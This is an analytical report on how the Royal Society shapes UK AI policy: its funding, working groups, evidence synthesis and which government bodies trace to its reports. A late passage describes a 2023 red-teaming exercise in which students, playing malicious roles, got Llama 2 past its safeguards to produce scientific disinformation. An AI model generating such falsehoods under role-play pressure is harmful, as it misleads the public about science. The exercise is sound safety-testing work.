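# The Royal Society's approach to AI policy and its influence in the UK

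## What is the Royal Society, and how does it try to shape AI policy?

The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences. It is a fellowship of scientists elected for life, a registered charity, and an adviser to government on scientific questions. Its members are Fellows and a smaller number of Foreign Members. The Society began a policy project on machine learning in 2015 and published a long report on it in April 2017. Since then it has mostly tried to shape AI policy by setting out evidence, finding out what the public thinks, and bringing experts and officials together. It has rarely pressed in public for a particular decision on AI, although 42 of its Fellows and Foreign Members asked it in September 2026 to declare an AI emergency.

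The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) defines machine learning as a technology that lets computers learn from examples and experience, in the form of data, whereas older programs followed step-by-step rules written by people. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have already sorted. The Society called this "narrow AI" because each system learned one particular function. Frontier AI is a later term for the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to change as the technology advances. Frontier risk is severe harm from those systems, including large-scale misuse and loss of human control. The difference between narrow and frontier AI matters when reading the 2017 report, which looked five to ten years ahead but was based on single-purpose systems.

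### Status, money and routes to ministers

Fellows run the Society and elect its Council, whose members are the charity's trustees. Each year the Fellows also elect up to 85 new Fellows and 24 new Foreign Members, and ministers have no vote in any of these elections.

Most of the Royal Society's income comes from government. *Standing up for science* (2025), the Society's annual report, puts its income at £157.6 million in the year to 31 March 2025. Of that, £117.5 million, or about 75%, came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that also handles AI policy. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the Society implies a government share of between 78% and 83% in each of the four years to March 2023. The apparent decline since then is partly due to accounting. DSIT gave the Society £250 million in March 2024 for a new fellowship scheme. The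 Society invested the money, and the £11.4 million it earned the following year was recorded as investment income. Counting those earnings as government money raises the share to about 82%.

The Society passes most of this money on to researchers. In 2024/25 it awarded £112.6 million in grants and spent £6.4 million on policy advice. Grant income of all kinds covered less than two fifths of the £9.3 million it classed as spending on "influencing", and investments, journals and conferences paid for most of the rest. So although the state does not directly fund most of the policy work, it funds most of what the Society does, which gives the Society a reason to stay on good terms with DSIT.

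The Royal Society's most formal route to ministers is the Council for Science and Technology (CST), which advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet on questions that cut across departments. Under CST's *Ways of working*, the presidents of the four national academies are members because of the office they hold. Its *Membership* page lists Sir Paul Nurse as President of the Royal Society. The *CST register of members' interests* (2011), last updated in September 2026, shows that Sir Adrian Smith's entry was removed when his presidency ended and that Nurse's was added.

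The Society's President benefits from having a seat on the Council, because the Government Chief Scientific Adviser co-chairs it and the Prime Minister replies to its advice in writing. But the President is one of about eighteen people on the Council, the minutes do not name speakers, and the Council can give its advice in confidence. An outsider is therefore unlikely to learn what the President argued for, let alone whether it made a difference.

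The Society also has personal ties to government. Mark Walport was Government Chief Scientific Adviser before he became the Society's Foreign Secretary, the officer in charge of its international work. Patrick Vallance, who became science minister in 2024, is a Fellow. The Society builds contacts at less senior levels too, through a pairing scheme that in 2025 matched 30 scientists with 15 civil servants and 14 parliamentarians.

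### From a question to a decision

A theory of change is an organisation's account, stated or implied, of how its activities lead to the results it wants. The Society's account is scattered over several documents, which together suggest roughly this sequence: choose a question, form an expert working group, synthesise the evidence, seek the public's views, publish, brief officials, and convene the people who could act. The Society describes each of these activities, but their order and the idea that each step contributes to the next are this report's inferences.

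A standing committee of the Society's Council "determines and directs" its policy work, according to the Society's *Science Policy Committee* page. The Society explains the evidence step most fully. *Evidence synthesis for policy* (2018), by the Royal Society and the Academy of Medical Sciences, defines evidence synthesis, in essence, as gathering what is known about an issue, across disciplines and kinds of source, for people who have to debate it or decide it. The report argues for this because researchers publish over two million papers a year and a single study, or even a single discipline, rarely answers a policy question.

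Synthesis in this sense ranges from the systematic review, which aims to capture all the relevant evidence and can take many months, to a quick pooling of expert knowledge in an emergency. What counts as evidence depends on the question. Perhaps only high-quality quantitative research will do for the effect of a drug on a disease, while for a complicated social question the academies would admit public opinion and even anecdote. They also accept that a synthesis that is 80% complete before the decision may be far more useful than a thorough one the day after, provided its limits are clear.

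The academies' four principles for evidence synthesis are that it should be inclusive, rigorous, transparent and accessible, as set out in *Four principles to make evidence synthesis more useful for policy*, a comment in *Nature* by Donnelly, Boyd and Wormald (2018). Boyd and Wormald were senior civil servants at the time, so some of the intended users of this advice helped to write the standard for it. The abstract, which appears under the title *Four principles for synthesizing evidence*, lists bodies that undertook to promote and adopt the principles, including the Government Office for Science and two government departments.

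The Royal Society's 2018 blog post *A glass of wine and some evidence synthesis* argues that policy rests on personal and political values and on what is practical, as well as on evidence, and that this makes a clear and unbiased statement of the science all the more important. On this view, scientists lay out what is known and politicians choose. The Society does not keep strictly to this division. Its 2017 report included several pages of recommendations, some on matters far from computer science, such as immigration and the school curriculum.

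Claire Craig, who led the Government Office for Science before becoming the Society's director of science policy, describes a less orderly process. In *How Does Government Listen to Scientists?*, Craig (2019) wrote that scientists should no longer be able to think that science alone will settle a policy question. She focuses on the moment when one person, usually a minister or a mayor, has to make a decision and then defend it in public. Good advice at that moment depends on personal relationships, empathy and practical detail as well as rigour. If she is right, briefing officials matters much more than its place near the end of the chain suggests, and it is also the step outsiders see least.

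Publishing a report does not by itself ensure that it will be received as intended. In *How Does Government Listen to Scientists?*, an essay for her publisher about the book, Craig recalled that even a broadsheet newspaper ran its coverage of the 2017 report next to a photograph of the Terminator.

The last step, from advice to results, is the least developed. In its annual report, the Royal Society lists informed decisions as the value of its advice to policymakers, and adds for everyone else that "Better policy decisions will lead to better outcomes." That may well be true, but it doesn't address the harder question of when and why a minister who has the evidence will act on it.

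### The machine learning project, 2015 to 2017

The project that produced the 2017 report best illustrates the Society's method. The Society set out to investigate the potential of machine learning and the barriers to realising it. A group that asks about barriers to a technology will tend to recommend ways of removing them, and the Society wrote openly of helping the UK "reap the full benefits".

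Peter Donnelly, a professor of statistical science at Oxford, chaired a working group of fourteen. Its members included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the lawyer Roger Brownsword, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, specialists in machine learning and robotics, and Demis Hassabis, the founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind. Three of the academics took company posts during the project: Yee-Whye Teh at DeepMind in August 2016, Neil Lawrence at Amazon the following month, and Zoubin Ghahramani at Uber in March 2017. By publication, four of the fourteen held positions at companies developing or using the technology, and a fifth, Hermann Hauser, was a technology investor. No member came from a trade union, a consumer body or a campaigning group.

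The Society had some safeguards. Members served as individuals and declared potential conflicts of interest, and the report lists their company positions with dates. Four outside reviewers read the text before the Society's Council approved it. The Society asked them to assess its technical content and presentation, but not to endorse its conclusions. One of them, Mike Lynch, founded the investment firm Invoke Capital.

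The group relied on submissions, workshops and its members' own judgement, so its evidence synthesis was far from a systematic review. It would be unfair to judge the project as if it had promised to follow the 2018 principles, because they did not yet exist.

To learn the public's views, the Society hired the polling company Ipsos MORI to run a survey and a public dialogue. A survey records what people already know or think, whereas in a dialogue people learn about a subject with experts and then give considered views. The survey's best-known result is that only 9% of people recognised the term "machine learning". But in the same research, 89% had heard of at least one of the applications that the interviewers described, and 66% had heard of programs that choose websites or advertisements to show people based on their browsing.

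Views in the dialogue were more mixed. In *Machine learning*, her slides for a debate that November, Craig (2017) sorted participants' initial views into four groups. Some could see the technology affecting their own lives, for good or ill; some thought it was important for society, with risks as well as benefits; some were suspicious of its purpose; and some could not see how it would work, because humans seemed too unusual for a machine to understand. Opinions then varied with how the technology would be used. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The impact on society of machine learning* (2017), a record of the debate, Craig said that some participants wanted a human involved in every key decision, while others thought a tired, overworked GP might make worse diagnoses than a machine.

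The report used material from the dialogue. The Society picked out research topics such as interpretability, privacy and fairness partly because progress there would address public concerns. It also had a defensive motive, writing that acting early would help to avoid "a potentially substantial backlash". The dialogue therefore served both to inform the advice and to help the technology gain acceptance, and those aims can conflict if people don't want the technology used in a particular way.

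The Society also published figures for the project's reach:

| Reported figure | What the Society counted |
|---|---|
| 60,000 digital interactions | Online viewings of its public events, and interactions with its infographics |
| 15,000 face-to-face encounters | Attendance at its public events on machine learning |
| 1,500 wider contributions | Dialogue participants and people at expert workshops |
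| 500 practitioners | The working group and reviewers, plus people at a conference workshop, a hackathon, two forums and a meeting with the environment department |

None of these figures measures influence. They count interactions rather than people, so someone who watched two videos presumably counts twice. More importantly, the two largest totals stop at 31 March 2017, before the report came out, so they can't reflect responses to its recommendations. They describe the audience for a public programme about machine learning, including a popular evening with the physicist Brian Cox at the Royal Festival Hall. On Craig's account of how government works, one well-briefed minister could matter more than the other 60,000 combined. Showing influence would require a decision, some sign that the people who made it drew on the Society's work, and a reason to think they would otherwise have chosen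 differently.

### Convening

The Society convenes people from research, government, industry and civil society, often without seeking an agreed position. Its partners in 2024 included a national academy and an AI company. In June it hosted the US-UK Scientific Forum, an annual meeting it organises with the US National Academy of Sciences. The theme, science in the age of AI, was also the title of a report the Society had published in May. In November it co-hosted an AI for Science Forum with Google DeepMind.

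The Royal Society's partner in June was another academy, and its partner in November was a company with a commercial stake in the answer, led by a Fellow who had sat on the 2017 working group. The Society mentions both events in its annual report and, to its credit, doesn't claim that either changed policy. The influence of such events is hard to trace because they are likely to produce personal contacts and a shared vocabulary, which leave little evidence even when they matter.

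### Industry, the state and hard conclusions

A sceptic could easily argue that working groups that include company staff, at an academy that gets three quarters of its income from the state, may avoid conclusions that either would dislike. This could happen without corruption, because fourteen people signing one report will tend to settle on what all of them can accept and drop the most awkward proposals first. The 2017 group advised against any overarching system of governance for machine learning and preferred to leave the matter to each sector, a position industry could welcome. At the debate in November, which the Society sponsored with Invoke Capital and Microsoft Research, Lynch warned of inappropriate regulation by people who did not understand the technology.

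The membership list is not enough to show whether company interests shaped that advice. Nine of the fourteen members were listed without a company or investment post, and there were legitimate reasons to regulate medicine and transport separately. Finding enough experts without drawing on industry would also have been hard, because companies were hiring the professors halfway through the project.

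The Society's reply, made in its annual report, is that its independence and the rigour of its work make it a trusted source of impartial advice, and that this trust gets its experts a hearing. This is partly right, since few of the people who approach officials offer disinterested advice. But the Society does not have to be mild to be independent. It readily campaigns for science funding. It published a manifesto for science before the 2024 general election and made its case at the Labour and Conservative party conferences that autumn. Blunt advice on AI would not lose the President the seat on the Council for Science and Technology either, because the seat comes with the office. The Society might lose some of the informal goodwill that Craig describes, but how much is a guess.

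## Which UK policies and institutions can be traced to its reports?

It is nearly impossible to prove that a policy came from a particular Royal Society report and would not have happened anyway, because we can't observe what the government would have done without the report. Some evidence can still make influence seem more or less likely. Officials may cite a report in a government text, or a policy may match a recommendation. The people who made a decision may also say what persuaded them. A report can only affect decisions that are still open, so its timing is also evidence.

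All of this evidence can mislead. A department gains some credibility by citing a national academy, whether or not anyone there changed their mind. A match between a recommendation and a later policy is weak evidence when almost everybody makes the same recommendation, such as training more specialists. Testimony is most useful when it comes from ministers and officials, but much of the testimony about the Society's influence comes from the Society and its partners.

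Below, influence is "documented" if decision-makers credited the Society's work with something they had not already settled. It is "plausible but shared" if the outcome fits the Society's advice but others gave the same advice, and "without trace" if there is neither a credit nor a reasonable match. Even documented influence does not prove that a report caused a decision, because a credited report may still have made no difference.

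### The call for a data steward

In June 2017 the Society and the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, published a joint report on how the UK governs data. They argued that the existing framework could not keep pace with technology. They called for a new, independent body to steward data governance as a whole, according to the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017). The Chancellor announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in the Budget on 22 November.

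In a statement that January, the Royal Society (2017) quoted the project's two chairs as hoping that their recommendations would inform "the best data governance framework". After publication, the academies held a seminar on what a stewardship body should do. The British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use*, which summarises the seminar, notes that the Budget announcement followed. Ottoline Leyser, the plant biologist who co-chaired the project, discussed the proposal with a House of Lords committee the day before the Budget, surely too late to affect it. A week after the announcement, Leyser (2017) wrote to the committee that the Centre "reflects our recommendations". Davis (2018), the British Academy's head of policy, went further in *The importance of governance in today's data driven world*, calling the Centre "in part a direct response" to the academies' recommendation.

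The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) consulted on plans for the Centre in June 2018. Its consultation paper, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), traces the Centre to the Budget, a commitment on data ethics in the 2017 Conservative manifesto, and "a number of wider calls" for a new body. A footnote attributes those calls to the two academies, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee and the Royal Statistical Society. In an annex, DCMS thanks the organisations behind fourteen reports and initiatives for "an important foundation for the design of the Centre". Two of the fourteen are the Society's: the joint report and its own report on machine learning.

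Several of these organisations had called for such a body before the academies did. In February 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a Council of Data Ethics within the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. In April 2016, fourteen months before the academies reported, the government agreed with the proposal for independent oversight and promised to consider how to set up such a council. Its reply is printed in the committee's *The big data dilemma* (2016). The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS responds to consultation regarding new data ethics centre* also dates its own campaign for a data ethics council to 2016. Nesta, an innovation charity, proposed a "machine intelligence commission" in February 2016. In October the Commons committee asked for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *Back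 to the future* (2016) reported. The manifesto also came before the academies' report, which was published three weeks after the general election.

So the academies did not give the government the idea. A better argument for their influence is that they supplied a detailed proposal just as ministers had a new manifesto commitment to carry out. In 2016 the government had promised only to consider a council, and by the summer of 2017 it still had not created one. The consultation paper's footnote fits this reading, since it cites 24 pages of the academies' report and a single page from each of the other two organisations. The paper also argues that governance should often apply to the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself, a point Leyser had made in her letter.

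On this evidence, the academies plausibly influenced the decision to create a body, though they were not the only influence. DCMS documented their contribution to the body's design by crediting them before the design was settled.

### What became of the Centre

The Centre only partly met the academies' request for an independent steward. The government set it up as an advisory body that DCMS sponsored and whose chair answered to the Secretary of State. In its consultation paper, DCMS promised to put the Centre on a statutory footing "as soon as possible" and called this critical to the Centre's independence and authority.

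In their joint response, the British Academy and Royal Society wrote that the plans "mirror many of the aspirations" in their report. They also asked for public dialogue to feature more prominently in the Centre's stated role. DCMS received more than 100 responses and made few changes. In its reply that November, also titled *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the department agreed that the Centre should help to shape public debate but ruled out large education campaigns. The Centre would start on an interim basis, with legislation to follow when parliamentary time allowed. The Centre's chair also had to agree the annual work programme with the Secretary of State, which gave it much less independence than the academies had in mind.

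The Centre gradually became part of the ministry. The terms of its advisory board ended in September 2023. When a member of the Lords asked about the board's status, the minister, Viscount Camrose, answered that the Centre would in future draw on expertise from across DSIT (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). In February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The announcement, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), calls it a "directorate" and says the new name better reflects its mission.

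DSIT broke up the unit in January 2025. Its work on public sector data and AI went to the Government Digital Service, its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems behave as intended) went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and its public attitudes team joined a group working on digital inclusion. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) presents the change as a way to bring specialists closer to the people adopting the technology. A team inside the department that promotes AI is poorly placed to steward the whole system of data governance or to tell ministers publicly that they are wrong, although the change may help adoption and the staff kept working on the same subjects.

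Davis worried in 2018 that the Centre would become one of many "talking shops". The government has since absorbed it. The academies had some influence over how the Centre began, but that gave them no control over what later ministers did with it.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The same report also contributed to the creation of an institution outside government, the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, announced the institute in March 2018 to study the ethical and social questions raised by data and AI, and committed £5 million over five years. The foundation said momentum had built through the Royal Statistical Society's Data Manifesto, the Commons committee's 2016 report and, "most recently", the academies' report.

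The Royal Society also helped plan the institute, as one of eight partners that the Nuffield Foundation had brought together over the previous six months. The others included the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and the trade association techUK. The Society's influence is therefore documented, although the foundation provided the money and made the final decision. Leyser had expected the two new bodies to complement each other, with the government's Centre handling nearer-term questions of law and regulation and the institute taking the longer view. The institute is closer to the independence that the academies wanted, but unlike the Centre, it has no formal role in advising government.

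### The machine learning recommendations

The Society's April 2017 report on machine learning made recommendations on data, skills, business and research. That October the government published a review of how to grow the UK's AI industry, by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti. The Royal Society's *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017) says that the Society "fed into" the review and lists five of the Society's recommendations with which the review was "consistent". The Society did not claim that Hall and Pesenti had taken any of the five from its report, or say what it had given them. It also noted that the review referred to the joint report on data governance.

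The review's eighteen recommendations, published separately as *Recommendations of the review* (2017), can be compared with what the Society had asked for.

The Royal Society's recommendations and Hall and Pesenti's are closest on skills. The Society wanted a funded programme of Masters courses, more PhD training, and ways to recruit and keep leading researchers in universities. Hall and Pesenti proposed an industry-sponsored Masters programme with a first cohort of 300, at least 200 more PhD places, and an international fellowship scheme. They also wanted universities to explore one-year conversion courses for graduates in other subjects, which is close to the Society's idea of training "informed users" of machine learning across the professions. The Society lists skills "from schools to universities" among the points of agreement. But it had asked schools to teach the key concepts of machine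 learning, and none of Hall and Pesenti's eighteen recommendations is about schools.

Both reports favoured openness and safer sharing of data, but their proposals differed. The Society wanted new models of data sharing that would protect privacy while giving carefully managed access to datasets such as those of the NHS. Hall and Pesenti proposed a specific model, the "data trust", in which organisations exchange data under a framework of agreed terms. The Society asked funders to pay for managing research data, while Hall and Pesenti asked the government to make sure that publicly funded researchers publish their data in machine-readable form. They also wanted researchers to have a default right to mine published work, which does not appear in the Society's summary of its recommendations.

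The Society's advice on business was more general. It wanted firms to have access to talent and advice, and it wanted the government to promote machine learning through its industrial strategy. The government-commissioned review recommended practical guidance for firms, more support for AI exporters, and government challenge funds that would attract AI projects. AI was one of the main themes of the Industrial Strategy published in November 2017, but by then the review had recommended much the same thing as the Society, so it is hard to tell how much the Society influenced the strategy.

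The review adopted less of the Society's research agenda than of its other proposals. The agenda named seven technical problems that needed support, including interpretability and security. The review's research recommendations were about institutions: a national role for the Alan Turing Institute, simpler licensing of university inventions, and shared computing capacity. Its closest proposal to the Society's list was for the Turing Institute and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, to develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The framework would help organisations explain the systems they already use, but it would not fund research into systems that are easier to understand.

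In their review, Hall and Pesenti recommended an AI Council to coordinate the sector, and the government announced one the following month. This recommendation can be traced into policy much more clearly than any of the Society's.

### Regulation by sector

The Society's machine learning report may have had more effect through its advice against an overarching system of governance. This advice was consistent with the call for a data steward, because the Society thought the use of data needed a new framework but machine learning as such did not.

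The UK government took much the same line for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK policy by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that the Society's report "broadly supported" the government's preference for an "agile" approach with no AI-specific rules. That wording is a little loose about the sequence, because the history finds this preference in the Industrial Strategy, which came out seven months after the Society's report. But the Commons committee had already concluded in October 2016 that further study should come before regulation, so the Society was joining a consensus. Its backing may well have made that position easier to defend, and a call from the national academy for an AI regulator would have been awkward for ministers. This kind of influence leaves almost no trace because no policy had to change.

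*AI in the UK*, the House of Lords AI Committee's April 2018 report, gives each of the Society's two 2017 reports its own heading in a survey of recent work, alongside the Hall-Pesenti review and the Industrial Strategy. The committee judged existing regulation sufficient, according to Ritchie and colleagues, and recommended a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when they used AI for significant or sensitive decisions. The headings show that the committee considered the Society's reports, but not that the reports changed its conclusions.

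In July 2022 the government still argued that it should regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". By September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted to abandon that approach. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's report, calls the law "patchy and confused", finds that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and asks for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its summary and introduction do not mention the Society, so they do not show whether it was among the more than 70 contributors of written evidence. The finding about coordination resembles the academies' complaint of 2017, although they wanted a steward for data rather than a regulator for AI.

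| Recommendation (2017) | Outcome | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an independent body to steward data governance | Government announced the Centre in November 2017; DSIT broke up its successor in January 2025 | DCMS named the academies among several callers; the government had agreed in April 2016 to consider a similar council | Plausible but shared |
| The academies' proposals for how that body should work | An advisory centre under a minister | DCMS cited 24 pages of the joint report and thanked the academies for helping to shape the design | Documented |
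| Steward new uses of data in the public interest | Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute | The foundation cited the joint report and included the Society among eight partners | Documented |
| Skills: Masters courses, PhD places, research leaders | Similar recommendations in the Hall-Pesenti review | Close match; the Society says it fed into the review | Plausible but shared |
| Skills: machine learning in schools | No counterpart in the review's recommendations | None | Without trace in the review |
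| Data: openness and safer sharing | Data trusts and open research data in the review | Match of aims more than of methods | Plausible but shared |
| Business: advice for firms and a place in the industrial strategy | Guidance and challenge funds in the review; AI prominent in the Industrial Strategy | General match | Plausible but shared |
| Research: seven named technical problems | A framework for explaining AI decisions in the review | Slight overlap on one problem | Without trace in the review |
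| No overarching governance of machine learning | Government relied on existing regulators | Ritchie and colleagues describe the Society as supporting the government's approach | Plausible but shared |

### The later reports

The influence of the Society's later work on AI is harder to trace, because in each case the government was working on the same subject, and that overlap is not evidence of who influenced whom.

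The Society's 2022 report on the online information environment came too late to influence the government's decisions to propose a regulator for online harms, in April 2019, and to choose the communications regulator, Ofcom, by the end of 2020. The report could have affected only the details of the bill that became the Online Safety Act 2023, which gave Ofcom powers over online platforms. Showing that it did would require finding a clause that changed after the report appeared and a minister or official who gave the report as a reason.

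The Society published reports in 2019 and 2023 on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing the personal information in it. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit also worked on these technologies until DSIT moved that work to the Government Digital Service. The government could easily have taken up the subject for its own reasons, so this overlap doesn't show that the academies' data report led to the work through the Centre. A regulator's guidance that adopted and cited one of the Society's specific proposals would be much better evidence of influence.

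DSIT's AI for Science Strategy is the obvious counterpart to *Science in the age of AI*, the Society's May 2024 report. Leaders of fourteen universities welcomed the strategy in a joint statement headed *AI for Science Strategy* (2026), and listed the areas in which universities would have a key role: training in AI methods, interdisciplinary research, careers for technical staff, links with industry, and data standards. The Society did not sign, but the statement was for universities, so its absence is not evidence about its influence. Attribution is difficult in this field because many of the recommendations are widely shared. The Society asked for more training and better data standards in 2017, but almost anyone asked how to help scientists use AI would recommend the same in some form.

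## Why does it stress near-term social questions, and how does that compare with a focus on frontier risk?

In 2017 the Royal Society advised regulating machine learning sector by sector, which suited the harms it was considering. Most involved an organisation using a single-purpose system to make decisions about individuals, such as a lender refusing someone a mortgage or an employer sifting job applications. The government's later work began with frontier risk, which could arise almost anywhere.

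### What the 2017 report treated as pressing

The 2017 report's priorities are clear from its chapter on society, although it doesn't rank harms. The chapter covers privacy and consent, biased decisions, systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, and who is responsible for mistakes. Many of the examples were real, including researchers who predicted people's ethnicity, sexual orientation and political views from their Facebook "Likes", and an insurer that planned to assess young drivers from their posts until Facebook blocked it. The Royal Society doubted that consent could protect people, because up to 33% claimed they usually read a website's terms and conditions, while server records suggested that 1% did. In another example, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk than doctors expected. Those patients survived more often because they got more intensive treatment, so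 a hospital that trusted the model might have cut back the care that was helping them.

Only two of the recommendations contain the word "urgent". One is for universities and funders to keep leading researchers in academia, and the other is for society to consider how to share the benefits of machine learning. Yet in the summary, the Royal Society lists sharing the benefits among "further questions for the future", along with the effects on work and how to steer the field towards broad social benefit. Forecasts about work varied. In one, 35% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation over the coming decades, while in another, machines could do more than 70% of the tasks in only 10% of jobs. The most distant problem on the Society's list was who would gain or lose from automation.

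The report has very little on loss of control. A short section called "Security and control" covers how to protect systems from cyber-attack, so that a malicious user or a virus can't take over a large network of connected devices and systems stay "under control of the rightful user". A single sentence then suggests research into unintended consequences and into the design and control of systems. The report's summary mentions security but not control. The pages on verification come closer to the later debate about frontier risk. They warn that a system may meet data far outside anything in its tests, and that a system that keeps learning after release may change its behaviour in ways nobody can formally guarantee against. But the Society presented this as a problem of making dependable products.

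The Society's methods also steered it towards near-term questions. Participants in its public dialogue discussed eight areas of use, from healthcare and policing to art, and worried about physical harm, replacement by machines, impersonal services and narrowed choices. They raised job losses without prompting, so the format did not wholly decide their answers, but people who have come to discuss driverless cars and medical diagnosis have little reason to bring up a general-purpose system that acts on its own. Evidence synthesis similarly favours problems that have already been studied. In 2017 there were plenty of studies of biased data, while the case for worrying about loss of control was mostly theoretical.

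### Stories about humanlike machines

The Society gave a further reason for focusing on near-term questions in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which came out of workshops it held with the Cambridge-based Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The paper argues that popular stories about AI in the English-speaking West swing between exaggerated hope and melodramatic fear, and usually portray AI as a humanlike robot.

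On this account, such stories can do harm by raising hopes too high, creating a bubble of hype that may damage funding and public confidence when it bursts. They can also inflate fears, which can lead to badly aimed regulation. And people arguing about a robot uprising may neglect software that is already sorting job applicants. The Terminator photograph that Craig found beside a newspaper's coverage of the 2017 report is a good example of the problem.

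The Society's own survey suggests that the public was less confused than this argument implies. Asked who should be accountable when machine learning goes wrong, 32% of respondents chose the organisation using the machine and only 3% chose the machine itself. Showing that fiction distorts debate also doesn't establish whether people can control advanced AI, since a risk can appear in fiction and still be real. The argument does help clarify what form the danger might take. Frontier risk doesn't require a humanlike body or hatred of people, and anyone watching for either could miss it.

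### Safety in scientific research

By 2024 the Society was writing more directly about safety, though still as it affects science. *Science in the age of AI* focuses first on opacity. Researchers often can't tell how an AI tool reached its result, and poor documentation, proprietary models and restricted access to code, data and computing power make this worse because other scientists can't reproduce the work. The report also covers misuse, including poisoned data, scientific misinformation and the malicious repurposing of models. For instance, someone might use a drug-discovery model to find poisons. The Society's agenda overlaps with frontier risk here, but the report is about scientists' use of AI and largely leaves out the risk of developers losing control of a system.

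The Society had already done some testing of its own. On 25 October 2023, a week before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it ran a red teaming exercise, in which people are allowed to attack a system to find its weaknesses, with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that audits AI. The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, a note on the results, describes how forty postgraduate students of health and climate science spent about two hours trying to get Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to produce scientific falsehoods. Each student took two of four roles: a well-meaning person who spreads errors by accident, a profiteer, an attention-seeker, and an operator running an organised campaign.

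The students submitted more than 260 responses from the model, most of them containing apparent misinformation. Llama 2's safeguards generally blocked familiar falsehoods about COVID-19 and climate change but did worse on specialised topics. The students got more disinformation in the three self-interested roles than in the well-meaning one. The model also cast doubt on things scientists agree about and obscured real disagreements, using the same authoritative tone for both.

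These results are useful but limited. The students tested one model, in English, and staff graded the responses quickly against a simplified scale. The exercise compared roles, rather than people with and without a language model, so it couldn't show how much Llama 2 added to what someone intent on deceiving people could already do. According to Time, Meta sent an observer and said it would use the findings to strengthen its safeguards. The event was part of a series called "Science x AI Safety", so the Society was using the summit's language for a subject it had been studying since its 2022 report on online information.

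### Frontier risk in UK policy

By contrast, the declaration from the Bletchley summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 concentrates on frontier AI and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though it also mentions fairness, bias and privacy. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed it. The government also launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That month a minister told Parliament that the institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

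Like the Royal Society, the institute produces evidence and leaves decisions to others. Asked about compulsory safety assessments, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that the institute's role was to build an evidence base, and that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated where people use them. The Society took a similar position in 2017. The institute's advantage is that companies let it examine models that outside academics may never see, though they do so voluntarily.

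A House of Commons committee wants to change that. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, finds that frontier AI is advancing faster than the country's ability to manage its risks, and lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

- no definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds
- no statutory power to get access to models
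- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

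The committee proposes using five approaches together: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. It argues that growth depends on safety because people will not adopt AI they do not trust. This reasoning is similar to that of the Society's 2017 working group.

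### How the two agendas differ

People who focus on near-term social questions and people who focus on frontier risk both call their subject safety. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The two groups differ mostly in emphasis, but this leads them to do different work.

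| | Near-term social questions | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Harms happening now or likely within about ten years | Harms from the newest models and their successors, including some that have never happened |
| Kind of evidence | Documented cases, published research, surveys and public dialogue | Tests of what models can do, investigations of incidents, insiders' testimony and forecasts |
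| Remedy | Data governance, sector regulators, training and redress | Access before release, containment, power to halt deployment and international agreement |
| Audience | Departments, regulators, professions and the public | Ministers, security agencies, other governments and a few AI companies |

Much of the dispute is about what evidence should justify a law. People who want documented cases before recommending one usually start with discrimination and privacy. Others think the first documented case of a catastrophe would come too late, so they have to rely on tests, near misses and expert judgement, which are easier to dispute.

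### The case for starting with observable harm

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights strengthened the case for a near-term focus by describing sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that falls disproportionately on Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public places without consent. These harms are already happening, so victims can give evidence, and often a regulator or court could act if Parliament gave it clearer powers. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability to the usually weaker organisations that use their systems, a problem lawmakers know how to fix.

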